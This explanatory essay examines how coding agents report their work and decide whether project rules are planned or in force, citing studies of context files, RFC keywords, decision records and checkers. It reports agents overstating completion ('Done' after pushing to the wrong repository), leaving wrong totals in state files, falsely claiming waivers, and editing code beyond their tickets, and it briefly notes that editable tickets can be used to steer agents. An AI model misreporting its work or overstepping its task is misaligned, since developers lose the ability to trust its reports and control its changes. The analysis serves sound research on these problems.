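A developer would have less trouble with a partial result if the agent reported it accurately. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from public projects to study the reports agents give when they stop work. They collected cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they classified, 110 overstated how complete the work was.

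In one of these cases, a developer wanted a page to list domains in a dropdown menu. The agent updated one form and the server code, and the project built successfully. The agent reported "All changes are in place", but the controls for adding and editing entries directly on the page were still plain text boxes. In another case, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its work to the wrong repository, so the pull request the developer wanted updated had not changed.

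The 110 claims don't show how often agents overstate their work, because Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent had already admitted a problem. For a better estimate of false reporting in general, they checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2%). That figure includes reports with wrong numbers or unfounded explanations, so the share that overstated how much work was complete would be lower.

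An agent that overstates its progress can make a planned rule look current. Suppose the billing team is moving to integer cents, and an agent converts three of the four modules but writes "all amounts are now in cents" in the project notes. The next agent to read the notes might then send cents to the fourth module, which still expects dollars.

### What the next session inherits

An agent's mistake can outlast its session if it ends up in the repository. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, although the correct total was 10. The wrong number was also in `STATE.md`, the project's state file. The developer noticed the jump and the agent corrected the file. Otherwise, a later session could have started from the wrong total.

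Comments can provide a more accurate warning. In *TODO*, the study of developers' comments about AI-generated code, 17 of the 81 comments marked incomplete code. One labeled a function from Gemini that only printed "TODO implement me". In 34 of the 81, developers expressed doubt about AI-generated code or noted that it still had to be checked.

An agent that reads such a comment at least has a sign that the code is provisional. However, developers wrote these comments between November 2022 and July 2025, so the study doesn't show whether coding agents label their own stubs. The researchers also found the comments by searching for words such as "TODO", so they could not count unfinished code that nobody had marked.

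In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how one agent's code affects the next agent's work. They removed the contents of selected functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests, then asked an agent to solve a further problem, starting from either the agent-written version or the original human one.

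In 12 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, the second agent solved fewer problems when it started from agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. The agent did better with agent-written code in three combinations and equally well in one. The clearest predictors of failing only with agent-written code were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors.

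This is direct evidence that one agent's choices can hinder another, at least for older models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But the inherited code worked and came with no false report. Stubs or overstated progress could hinder the next agent more, or a capable agent might notice them and finish the work.

Nobody seems to have measured whether later agents believe an earlier agent's false report. Yang and colleagues leave the question to future research. Many probably would, given how readily agents follow written rules that the code contradicts, but they may check a progress note more carefully because it is a description. An experiment could give agents the same half-finished migration with an accurate progress note, an overstated one or none, and count how often they check the remaining modules before relying on them.

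## Can the wording of a sentence show whether it applies now?

The wording of a sentence can only partly show whether a rule applies now. It often shows how strongly the rule binds, because technical standards define words for that purpose. It much less often shows when the rule starts, which code it covers or whether the team has agreed to it. Researchers have tested how well language models recognize obligations, but they don't appear to have published a test of whether models can tell planned rules from current ones.

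### Force, time, reach and adoption

A rule can state its force, time, reach and adoption. Force is how binding the rule is, as in "must", "should" or "may". Time is when it applies, such as now, from a certain date or after an event. Reach is the code it covers, such as the whole repository or only new functions. Adoption is whether the team has decided on the rule or someone has only proposed it.

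The wording of "Store money as integer cents", the line from the billing example, shows only that it is an instruction. The possible histories behind the line differ mainly in when the rule applies and whether the team has adopted it, so an agent can't tell from the wording which history is true. Without that information, readers assume that an instruction in a project file applies now, covers everything and has the team's approval. These assumptions work for most lines, because most lines are current.

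A team could state all four things by writing "Since March 1, new billing code must store money as integer cents, as agreed in the February design review." But wording can show only what the writer believed at the time, and the team might have reversed its decision in June and forgotten to update the line.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The best-known definitions come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as "an absolute requirement of the specification". SHOULD allows exceptions only when readers have a valid reason and have weighed the full implications. MAY marks an item as optional.

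These definitions specify only the force of a requirement, without giving a start date or separating new code from old. MUST also binds only people who want to comply with the specification, and the word doesn't show whether a project has agreed to comply. Bradner notes that the force of the words depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in. A MUST in a proposal that the team rejected therefore binds nobody, and a reader can learn of the rejection only from outside the sentence, such as from the document's status field.

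Twenty years later, Leiba (2017) clarified in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* that the keywords have their defined meanings only in capitals. A lowercase "must" keeps its ordinary English meaning. Leiba adds that plenty of binding text uses none of the keywords, so an agent can't treat a line as optional just because it lacks a MUST. This matters for context files, where Zarzycki found that plain commands such as "Run the tests" are the most common form of instruction, even though 80.9% of projects' instruction sets mark at least one rule as mandatory.

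Capitalized words in a context file may not have their official definitions either. Writers who want those definitions are supposed to include a standard paragraph near the start of the document, and without it a MUST could be mere emphasis. Bradner also asks writers to save these words for cases where systems have to work together or could cause harm, and "You MUST use 2-space indentation" fits neither case. If a team capitalizes every preference, its capitals no longer show which rules matter most.

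### "Shall", "will" and "should"

Engineers who write requirements for a whole system often mark them with "shall". In NASA's *System Engineering Handbook*, "shall" marks a requirement, "will" a fact or a declaration of purpose, and "should" a goal.

Conventions for "will" conflict, though it looks like the natural word for a plan. *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* gives the rules that IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has for its own standards. Frühauf's *Sharing My Doubts on Shall / Should / Will etc* quotes a 2011 textbook by Pohl and Rupp. Southeastern Louisiana University's *Specification Do’s & Don’ts* gives advice on writing specifications, and *Rule 1.5. Construction of rules and standards* (2026) explains the terms in California's court rules.

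| Convention | Meaning of "will" |
|---|---|
| NASA | A fact or a declaration of purpose |
| IEEE | A statement of fact, never a requirement |
| Pohl and Rupp | A future requirement |
| Southeastern Louisiana University | A mandatory requirement |
| California's court rules | A prediction or future contingency, with no duty |

The meaning of "should" also varies. Bradner requires a good reason to depart from a SHOULD, while NASA uses "should" only for goals and California uses it for nonbinding recommendations. A developer writing a context file may have none of these conventions in mind.

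One likely reason the conventions cover time so little is that they were developed for systems nobody had built yet. IEEE (1998), in its *Recommended Practice for Software Requirements Specifications*, addresses "software to be developed" and warns that applying the practice to finished software could be counterproductive. In such a document, every "shall" describes the future system, and readers know it. Once the document is kept alongside existing code, the same "shall" could describe a feature that is finished, in progress or dropped.

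Frühauf argues that writers should keep the due date out of the sentence, because dates change during a project and somebody would have to edit the requirement each time. He would store the date as a separate attribute or show it through the order of the team's task list. This works for people who can see the task list, but a coding agent that receives only the sentence gets no date.

IEEE has since replaced its 1998 practice with a joint international standard. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a "condition" as a circumstance or event under which a requirement applies, and a writer can include one in the sentence. It covers adoption with a separate term, "baseline", which means a formally approved version fixed at a specific time. Adoption is therefore a property of the approved version, and a requirement's wording can stay the same when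 the team approves it.

NASA treats exemptions similarly, defining a waiver as a documented authorization that releases a project from a requirement. By that definition, when the coding agents told Shafique and colleagues that a feature had been waived, the claim was wrong if no document existed, however the requirement was worded.

### Entries marked "to be determined"

Requirements documents often contain "to be determined", or TBD, where somebody still has to make a decision. IEEE considers a specification with a TBD incomplete, but accepts that writers occasionally need one. Each TBD should come with a note explaining why the answer is unknown, what has to happen to settle it, who is responsible and by when.

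NASA prefers that writers give their best estimate and mark it "to be resolved", or TBR, with a rationale and the same details about the action, the person and the deadline. It also wants a complete list of these entries kept with the requirements. NASA's *Incomplete, Missing, Or Unclear Software Requirements* treats more than ten unresolved entries in one document as a warning sign that the requirements lack detail.

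The extra details help an agent as much as they help a colleague. Suppose a developer asks for a job that deletes old invoices, and the policy reads "Retention period: TBD. The compliance lead will confirm the legal minimum by March 15." The agent knows whom the developer should ask. If it is already June, the agent also has reason to suspect that somebody has made the decision and recorded it elsewhere.

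A TBR lets work continue, but it also gives the agent a number to copy. An agent that reads "90 days (TBR)" might write 90 into the code without the mark, and the next reader would think the value was settled. That does little harm if the value is a font size, but if it controls when invoices are deleted, they may be lost permanently. A bare TBD doesn't guarantee caution either, since Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents often carry on without a value they need.

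### Eight sentences from a project

The table shows what a careful reader could conclude from each sentence alone, taking the words in their ordinary sense. "Open" means the reader couldn't tell from the wording whether the sentence applies now.

| Sentence | Force | Time | Reach | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All endpoints must be authenticated" | Mandatory | Open | All endpoints | Open |
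| "The API will require authentication" | Open | Probably after the day of writing | The API | Open |
| "Do not import X; we are replacing it" | Prohibition | At once for new imports | Open for old imports | Decided when written |
| "TBD: retention period" | Open | Open | Open | No value chosen when written |
| "Each service should have its own database" | Open | Open | All services | Open |
| "We are moving to string identifiers" | Open | Under way when written | Open | Decided when written |
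| "From version 5, plugins must be signed" | Mandatory | From version 5 | Open for older plugins | Open |
| "The API stores amounts as integer cents" | None, if it is a description | The day of writing | The API | Open |

"All endpoints must be authenticated" could equally be a rule in force today or a rule for the finished system, because "must" has no future form in English. "All" can't be literal either, because a login endpoint has to accept people who haven't authenticated yet. If an agent finds three unauthenticated endpoints, they could be defects, intended exceptions or work the team hasn't reached.

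"The API will require authentication" suggests that the API doesn't require it yet. But the team may have added authentication later without updating the sentence. "Will" can also describe present behavior, as in "The API will return an error if the token is missing." An agent that dismissed every "will" as a plan would therefore miss accurate descriptions. It would also miss mandatory requirements in documents that use "will" to state them, as Southeastern Louisiana University does.

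"Do not import X; we are replacing it" is the most informative of the eight. The command applies to new imports immediately, and the reason explains why old ones remain, so an agent needn't take them as evidence that the team has abandoned the rule. The sentence doesn't specify what to use instead, or whether an agent should remove an old import from a file it is editing for another purpose. It also can't show whether the replacement has stalled, which was also unclear for the `pkg/og/` folder that Ghimire and Damian examined.

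"TBD: retention period" settles almost nothing. If the line came with a template, the team may never have intended to delete any data.

"Each service should have its own database" is a goal under NASA's convention and close to an order under Bradner's. In everyday English, "should" can also express an expectation, as in "The build should take two minutes." An agent that read the database sentence as an order might split a database that other services depend on.

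"We are moving to string identifiers" shows that the project has decided to switch, but not whether the next endpoint should already return strings. Unlike the rule that Zhu and colleagues tested, it doesn't mention the new endpoint or state that it overrides the old code.

"From version 5, plugins must be signed" is the clearest about time, because an agent can compare "version 5" with the project's version number. In the international standard's terms, "From version 5" is a condition. Many rules in context files have a different kind of condition. According to Zarzycki, 54.7% of instruction sets tie a rule to a moment in the workflow, such as before a commit. An agent can learn from those conditions when to carry out the rule during a task, but not when the project adopted it.

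The sentence "The API stores amounts as integer cents" is easy to check against the code. But if the code uses floating point, the sentence might be outdated or come from a design document that described the planned system in the present tense.

### Research on ambiguous requirements

IEEE considers a specification unambiguous only if every requirement in it has exactly one interpretation. That standard is hard to meet in ordinary English, which IEEE calls inherently ambiguous. IEEE recommends that an independent party review the text.

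Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, measured how ambiguity affects models that write code. They count a requirement as ambiguous only if two plausible readings would produce functions with different outputs for at least one input. For example, "remove duplicate occurrences" could turn the list 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3 or into 1, 3. The researchers took 1,304 small programming tasks and made four ambiguous versions of each: one with a word that has two meanings, one with a phrase that has two meanings, one with unclear grammar and one without a necessary detail.

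Every model did worse on the ambiguous versions, and GPT-4's performance fell by more than 30%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since a model can choose a reasonable reading that isn't the original one. More worryingly for developers, models often produced incompatible functions from the same text on different runs. When asked to look for ambiguity, they detected most of it but also flagged clear requirements, and they consistently failed to find the exact source of the ambiguity or resolve it.

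An unlabeled plan fits this definition of ambiguity, because a refund function would store a different number depending on whether "Store money as integer cents" is a current rule or a planned one. However, Yang, Hu and colleagues left out pragmatic ambiguity, which depends on unstated intentions and assumptions, because it is rare in descriptions of single functions. Whether a team has adopted a rule is usually one of these unstated assumptions.

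Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, studied requirements that readers might interpret differently because they know different things about the project or its field. On two real specifications, the best of four small models reached an average recall of 0.75, so it missed about a quarter of what it should have found. The framework could suggest clearer versions, but a requirements analyst still had to confirm what the specified system was meant to do. Planned rules seem to need the same confirmation, because a model can notice that a sentence has two readings without knowing which one the team intends.

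### Do language models recognize obligations?

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) gave language models short descriptions of situations and asked whether each one expressed an obligation. They tested 445 everyday situations that they had labeled as involving no obligation and 445 real obligations, with and without an added "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to".

| Model and situations | Called an obligation, without the added word | With the added word |
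|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, everyday situations | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, real obligations | 6% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, everyday situations | 1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, real obligations | 6% | 93% |

These models relied almost entirely on the keyword, which also influenced people, but much less. On a scale from 0 to 5, adding the keyword raised the average human rating of everyday situations from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's rating from 0.10 to 4.90.

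It is debatable how many of these answers were mistakes. "You must take an umbrella" has the form of an obligation, even if no law or moral duty requires umbrellas, and the question was partly about the sentence's meaning. The models are also well over a year old. Still, the result suggests that a model that reacts mainly to the word "must" could mistake a plan for a current rule. For example, "We must be on integer cents by summer" contains "must" but describes a goal. Park and colleagues did not test this, since they varied force but not time or adoption.

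The grammar of a command such as "Run the tests" marks it as an instruction, and agents in other experiments readily followed such lines. The 6% therefore doesn't mean that models overlook context-file rules that lack a keyword.

Models also write with fewer obligation words than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that GPT-5 used them at about 0.35 times the human rate in one collection of answers to people seeking advice. Agents may write context files differently, but if they use fewer obligation words there too, a missing "must" in an agent-written file would be weak evidence that the rule is optional.

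The most recent accuracy figures come from Zarzycki, who used three Claude 5.5 models to label lines from context files. He labeled 60 statements himself before seeing the models' answers. Excluding references, such as pointers to other documents, the models agreed with him 82% to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a description or a rule. Each comparison covered only 45 to 48 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%. Zarzycki was also the only human reviewer, so some of the disagreements may have been his mistakes.

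If current models disagree with a person about one line in six on that simpler question, they would probably find it at least as hard to tell planned rules from current ones. Zarzycki's categories cover force, conditions and reasons, but he reports none for whether a rule is planned. In a direct test, models could classify lines whose status the team has confirmed, first from the sentence alone and then with access to the repository. The difference in accuracy would show how much of the answer is in the wording.

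### Why a reason helps

When a rule states its reason, an agent can check whether the reason still holds. For example, a context file might say "Do not upgrade the PDF library; version 4 breaks invoice printing." An agent can look up whether a later version fixes the problem. If the line stated only the ban, the agent couldn't tell from it whether the problem had been fixed.

The reason for a rule can also show whether it applies to existing code. If a team bans a library because its license forbids commercial use, old imports are as much of a problem as new ones. But if the team bans it because a replacement is on the way, they can presumably remove the old imports later.

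A reason given for a rule helps show whether the rule applies now only if it is about the project's situation. For example, "because floating point causes rounding errors" justifies using integer cents equally well whether the sentence is a current rule, a plan or a line from a template.

Standards bodies have long asked writers to give reasons for their rules. Bradner wants authors to explain the security consequences of ignoring a rule, because most readers "will not have had the benefit of the experience and discussion" behind it. An agent starting a new session lacks that background too. NASA asks for a rationale with every requirement, including the assumptions behind it, and wants the team to confirm those assumptions before formally approving the document.

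In Zarzycki's census of context files, 74.0% of directives gave no reason, although 82.9% of instruction sets gave one at least once. Only 10.8% of repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. An agent could check a rule for expiry only if the stated reason concerns the project's situation. The census doesn't show how many reasons do, but such rules make up at most 26% of the total, and perhaps far less.

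Zarzycki points out that we don't yet know whether agents would use more reasons if they had them. They might also use them badly. A rule can have several purposes even if its author wrote down only one. An agent that sees that the bug in the PDF library has been fixed might upgrade the library and break something else that the ban was protecting. A reason that no longer holds is good grounds for asking whether the rule still applies, but it doesn't prove that the team has dropped it.

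## What other evidence shows whether a rule is in force?

When a rule's wording doesn't show whether it applies now, an agent can check the document's status, any linked ticket or decision, the line's edit history, the automated checks that enforce the rule, and how far the code complies. The first three mainly help show whether the team adopted the rule, and the last two help show whether anyone enforces it. The list runs roughly from fewest steps to most, since reading a document's header takes one step and checking a whole system can take hundreds. Nobody seems to have tested this order, or any other, with coding agents.

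### The document's status

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which defined MUST and SHOULD, publishes its finished specifications in a numbered series called RFCs. Before that, they circulate as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can write. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts*, drafts "have no formal status". A draft may have no standing until, for instance, a working group adopts it or it becomes an RFC. The label "call for adoption" shows only that a group is considering a draft and has not yet reached consensus.

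A keyword such as MUST in a draft does not bind anyone, as an Internet-Draft from July 2026 shows. In *Vibeslop Confessions*, Steele and Lavelle (2026) describe how people build software with AI agents, based on interviews and their own experiments. They include the standard paragraph that gives MUST its official meaning of an absolute requirement, and they write in the security section that organizations "MUST maintain prompt revocation procedures" for credentials they delegate to agents. But they explain in the introduction that such wording is meant to record what practitioners consider important, "not to claim that any single way of working has been agreed".

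The disclaimer is on page 3 and the requirement is on page 24, so an agent that searched for MUST and opened only the matching passage would miss the disclaimer. A second agent, running in Codex CLI, helped to expand the security section, so a model may have chosen some of the keywords. The advice is sensible, and a company could make it binding internally by adopting it as policy.

Some details near the top of a draft can also mislead, because a draft can look old, frequently revised and up to date without anyone having agreed to it. Kumari (2026) illustrates this in *Just because it's an Internet-Draft doesn't mean anything... at all*, a deliberately nonsensical draft that includes rules about which protocols should send a warning about eels. Its "intended status" is Standards Track, which records only what its author is aiming for. It has existed since 2014 and has had more than 20 revisions,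 some of which changed little besides the version number and date. The IESG (2012), the IETF's steering group, explained that an unchanged draft normally leaves the directory after six months, but each new version restarts that limit.

Python uses more detailed labels. Its Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs) are design documents for changes to the language or to how its developers work. According to *PEP Purpose and Guidelines* (Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues, 2000), editors check a draft's form, number it and merge it into the main branch of the PEP repository. Python's elected Steering Council, or its delegate, later decides whether to accept it. A file on the main branch may therefore be only a proposal.

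Many software teams keep architecture decision records, short files that each explain one significant decision. Michael Nygard proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). A record is "proposed" until the people involved agree, and then "accepted". If the team later changes its mind, it keeps the record but marks it "deprecated" or "superseded", with a reference to the replacement.

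The same label can mean different things in these systems:

| Label | Where | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | IETF's index of drafts | The draft has not expired or been replaced | Whether anyone agrees with it |
| Active | PEPs | Guidance or a process with no planned end | Whether readers must follow it, since they may ignore informational PEPs |
| Accepted | PEPs | Python's leadership approved it, but the code is unfinished | Whether problems in building it will lead to rejection |
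| Accepted | Decision records | The people involved agreed | Whether anyone has carried it out |
| Provisional | PEPs | Approved for inclusion, subject to feedback | Whether it will last, even if it is already in a release |
| Final | PEPs | The code is complete and merged | Whether later changes have altered it |

An accepted decision can state a rule that is planned but not yet in force. Decisions in Nygard's format begin with "We will", whether the team starts today or next year. Cognitect found records in this format especially useful for longer-term intentions, such as those of clients who were stabilizing one system while planning a larger redesign.

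An agent that copies a rule from a ten-year-old PEP marked "Final" could be following one that developers have since changed. Warsaw and colleagues treat a PEP as "a historical document rather than a living specification" once the Steering Council has settled it, and they direct readers to Python's reference manuals for current behavior.

Most project text has no formal status label. Ghimire and Damian cite a 2023 study by Buchgeher and colleagues, which found that decision records are rare in open-source projects. A missing label is therefore weak evidence of whether a rule is in force, and an existing label can be out of date.

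### A linked ticket or decision

A link can lead to a record of the decision. When Python's leadership accepts or rejects a PEP, the header should gain a "Resolution" field with a link to the announcement. PEPs also have a "Discussions-To" field that links to the debate. An agent that followed only that link might find ten people in favor of a change and conclude that the project had adopted it.

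The agent should also check for later decisions. If the Steering Council asks the person it appointed to decide on a PEP to step down, any earlier acceptance lapses and the PEP becomes a draft again. In a repository with decision records, the agent can search later records for the same subject, in case somebody replaced a decision and forgot to mark the old record.

Tickets are harder to interpret, since a closed ticket can mean that the work is finished, that the team rejected it, or that work described in an on-hold TODO comment can now begin. They are also easier to tamper with. Steele and Lavelle warn that anyone who can edit a ticket may be able to influence an agent that reads it. A comment reading "approved, go ahead" is evidence of a decision only if its author had the authority to make that decision.

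A decision record often explains why the team chose the rule, which a ticket's status can't show. According to Cognitect, a newcomer who doesn't know the reasons behind a past decision can only accept or change it blindly. The same is true of an agent without the record.

### The history of the line

Version control shows who added a line, when, and what else changed in the same commit. GDS, the British government's digital service, recommends storing decision records there for that reason. An agent should check the history of the individual line, since a recent edit elsewhere in the file is weak evidence about that line. It should also skip commits that only moved or reformatted the text, because they make an old line look new.

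The other changes in the commit that added a rule are often more informative than the commit's date. If a developer added "Use logging for status messages" while replacing every `print` call, the line probably described the new code and applied immediately. If the same line was added with design notes and no code, it was more likely a plan. If it came with a dozen template files, it may have been copied in without anyone deciding to adopt it.

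*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) gives this reading some support. It examined pull requests written by coding agents in popular projects. When a pull request changed code and documentation in separate commits, the code came first in 82.5% of cases. Documentation that precedes its code is therefore unusual in agents' work and may be worth checking. However, the figure covers all kinds of documentation, and a rule for future code might naturally come before that code.

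The author's name on a commit can mislead, because an agent may have written the line. About a quarter of the context files that Ghimire and Damian studied first appeared in a commit with a visible trace of an agent. In three projects, commits made with an agent's help contained both a rule and some of the code that broke it. The lack of a trace doesn't rule out an agent, since the researchers found signs of one in 3 of 53 commits they had classed as ordinary. A developer may also have read and approved an agent's line, so the review of the change matters more than who wrote the line.

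Age isn't a reliable guide to whether a line is outdated. Of the path claims that Ghimire and Damian saw go out of date, 34% did so within a week of being written and only 16% lasted more than three months. The study was short and would have missed many slower cases, but it shows that a line written last week can already be wrong.

### Automated checks that enforce the rule

A check that blocks merging is the most direct evidence that a rule applies to new code now. Some context files in the same study mention such a check, for example in the note "enforced by ESLint no-restricted-imports". ESLint checks JavaScript and TypeScript code against a list of rules. An agent shouldn't rely on the note alone. It can open the ESLint settings to see whether the rule is there, which folders it covers, and whether a violation blocks the change or only produces a warning.

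The settings can be more accurate than the prose because some projects list their exceptions only there. These lists are especially useful during a migration. If the settings ban MUI everywhere except in 74 named files, the ban is a current rule for new files and a planned rule for those 74.

Checks also seem to make teams act on violations. In a study cited by Ghimire and Damian, a project checked its architecture automatically whenever developers integrated changes, so the team could fix violations before each release. But in the study by Buckley and colleagues, where a tool only reported violations to architects, most violations remained. The two studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

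A check can still enforce an outdated rule, because it keeps running until somebody removes it. It can also miss violations. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten architecture checkers reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in the test code. A test may also be too weak to matter. The unfinished options in `less`, for example, passed their tests because the program accepted those options.

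The lack of an automated check is only weak evidence that a rule isn't in force, because many current rules are enforced only by review. Some can't be checked automatically, such as a rule that a colleague must approve any change to the pricing model.

### How far the code complies

If nearly all the code follows a rule, the team has probably adopted it, although the code might comply by coincidence. If much of the code breaks it, the rule could be a plan, a leftover or a current rule that people neglect. The trend can narrow this down, as the number of forbidden imports shows for two rules from Ghimire and Damian:

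| Rule | When written | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not import MUI; the team is actively removing it | 132 | 74 |
| Do not import `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |

The MUI migration was active, at least during that period. A falling import count would be weaker evidence without the team's note that it was removing the library, because the team might have deleted old screens for other reasons. The commits that removed the imports would show whether developers replaced them with something else.

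The flat count for `encoding/json` has several possible explanations, which an agent could partly separate by looking at individual files:

| Explanation | What the agent would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The rule covers only new code | Newer files use the replacement |
| The migration has stalled | Older commits removed imports, then stopped |
| Nobody has started | The replacement is missing or hardly used |
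| The rule has unwritten exceptions | The imports are all in one kind of file |
| Additions cancel out removals | The total is the same, but the files differ |
| Too little time has passed | The team wrote the rule only weeks before the second count |

The published counts don't show which of these applies, but a lack of progress was normal over the roughly two months that the study typically covered. Of the 51 rules that the program flagged as already broken when they were written, it still flagged 50 at the end, and only 29 of the 7,480 later commits removed a forbidden import. Two years without progress in a busy project would be much stronger evidence that the migration had stopped.

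An agent also has to check whether new code complies with the rule, which the total number of violations can't show on its own. If a project doubles in size while its forbidden imports stay at 107, the new code is following the rule, and an agent should probably follow it too. But the count would also stay at 107 if nobody had written any new code.

### Testing a statement against the code

An agent can check an import rule by counting imports, but to check a statement about what a program does, it has to run the code. It can do this by turning the statement into a test. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) automates writing and running such tests for comments that describe a single function.

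One tool uses a language model to list the behaviors a comment describes and write a test for each, then runs the tests on the existing code. A failure might mean the comment and the code disagree, but it might also mean the model wrote a bad test. To tell which, the tool has the model write a new version of the function from the comment alone and runs the same tests on that version.

| Existing code | New code written from the comment | Interpretation |
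|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The comment and the code agree on this point |
| Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong |
| Fails | Passes | The comment and the code probably disagree |
| Passes | Fails | The new code is unreliable, so the tool reports nothing |

Kiecker and colleagues tested CASCADE on 71 Java functions whose developers had later corrected the comment, along with the 71 corrected versions. Of the tool's 17 alarms, 15 were right (88% precision), but it found only 21% of the mismatches. Without the second version of the code, it would have found 41 mismatches but raised 27 false alarms.

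Accurate comments are far more common than inaccurate ones in real projects. When the researchers used nine accurate comments for every inaccurate one, precision fell to 39%, so about six alarms in ten were false. Results were similar on open-source projects. In the nine where the tool found genuine problems, it raised 74 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 30. They judged 17 of those too minor to report and told the maintainers about the other 13, 10 of which have been fixed.

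These results came from small, older models, and a current agent could probably write better tests. Even so, running the tests worked better than asking the same model directly. When the researchers asked whether each comment matched its code, precision on the balanced set was between 53% and 59%, barely better than guessing. The answers also changed depending on whether they asked if the comment and code were consistent or inconsistent.

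A failed test shows that code and its documentation disagree, but not which is right, as three of the tool's discoveries show. In Apache's Commons Lang library, the comment for `startsWithAny` described the function as case-insensitive, but it was case-sensitive. The developers corrected one word in the comment. In Bogus, which generates test data, the code was wrong. A function that was supposed to return a random number within a given range crashed for some very large values. In RustQuant, a finance library, a function that sets a value returned the difference from the old value. The developers intended this, but the documentation didn't mention it.

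CASCADE's test results followed the same pattern in all three cases. A comment describing a feature planned for next month would produce that pattern too, because the existing code would fail the test and the model's new code, which implements the plan, would pass. The second stage protects against misreading the text, but the agent still needs the status, the decision and the history to tell whether the text is in force.

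### Which documents agents look for and read

Gao and Chen analyzed 557 real coding sessions to see what agents consult. Agents searched for, read or wrote documentation 3,033 times, in 57% of the sessions. They usually did so on their own initiative, and only 20% of the interactions followed a user's instruction.

| Type of document | Share of all interactions | Share of searches and reads |
|---|---|---|
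| Instruction files for agents | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Agents' own working notes | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Tasks and requirements | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| READMEs | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Architecture documents and decision records | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Changelogs | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Only one interaction involved a contributing guide, which often contains a project's rules for changes. Agents consulted their own plans, brainstorms and logs more than five times as often as architecture documents and decision records. These working notes may record what one agent meant to do, which is weaker evidence of a team's decision than an accepted record.

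The low figure for decision records doesn't prove that agents ignore them, since many of the projects may have had none. The file types are also approximate, because a language model sorted the ambiguous files and nobody checked the classification by hand. Instruction files are probably undercounted, because the study couldn't detect those that the harness loaded at the start of a session.

Gao and Chen also found no case in which an agent openly used a document to check the code, compared two documents, or followed a link from one to another. Agents ran a test within three steps of consulting a document 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. They may have made some of these comparisons in their reasoning, which the logs don't capture, and the study didn't measure how often agents look at version history. Still, agents seem unlikely to inspect a rule fully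 unless asked.

### The checks applied to one security policy

Suppose the billing project's security policy includes the line "All endpoints must be authenticated". A developer asks an agent to add an endpoint that exports invoices. Three of the project's 40 endpoints answer requests without authentication.

The agent starts with the status. The policy is marked "Draft", which suggests that the rule is only a proposal.

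Next, the agent follows a link in the policy to a decision record marked "accepted" and dated May. The record reads "We will require a token on every endpoint that returns customer data." No later record replaces it. The team has adopted a rule that is narrower than the policy's "all endpoints" but still covers endpoints that return invoices, since invoices are customer data. The agent doesn't yet know whether the rule has taken effect.

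According to the history, somebody wrote the policy in January, before the decision, and nobody has edited it since, so the "Draft" label was right when it was written but is now outdated.

The agent then looks for a check and finds a test that calls every endpoint without a token and blocks the merge if any request succeeds. The test exempts three endpoints: the login page, a page that reports whether the server is running, and an old sales report with a note to add a token later. So the rule already applies to new endpoints.

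Finally, the agent compares the list with the code. The three open endpoints are the ones on the list, which had 11 entries when the team created it in June, so the team is still working through the old endpoints. The rule is current for the new invoice export and planned for the sales report, while the login and server pages look like permanent exceptions. The agent should require a token for the invoice export and leave the other three endpoints alone.

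The same policy would be much harder to interpret without the decision record and the test. The agent would have a draft from January and, say, 11 endpoints that were open then and are still open now. It could call each endpoint to confirm that it was open, but the results wouldn't show why. It would still have to ask the team whether anyone had approved the draft.

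## When should an agent comply, ask or only report?

An agent should follow a rule without asking if the rule is probably in force, the task covers the change, and a mistake would do little harm. It should ask first if a wrong guess would do serious harm, and only report if the change lies outside the task. It therefore has to decide whether the rule applies now and whether the task permits the agent to act on it, two questions that are easy to confuse.

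### A rule in force is not permission to act

Suppose a current rule in the billing project requires a token on every endpoint that returns customer data, but an old customer report still accepts requests without one. A developer asks an agent only to fix a typo in the report's heading. The agent should fix the typo and mention the missing token check without adding it. Adding the check would shut out every program that fetches the report without a token, and a colleague may already have scheduled the change for next week.

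An agent can also have permission to make a change that no current rule requires. If the developer writes "Start moving the invoice module to integer cents", the request covers that work even if the project's move to cents is still a plan.

| | The task covers the change | The task doesn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is in force | Comply | Report the violation |
| The rule is planned | Follow the plan only as far as the request does | Leave the code alone |
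| The rule's status is unclear | Ask, or choose the cheaper mistake | Report the conflict |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires a code change, so an agent can handle old code outside its task without finding out whether the rule is in force. The rule's status matters mainly for code the agent has to write or change anyway. The agents at Google that edited code for tickets nobody had mentioned did not have permission to make those edits, even when the ticket described real work.

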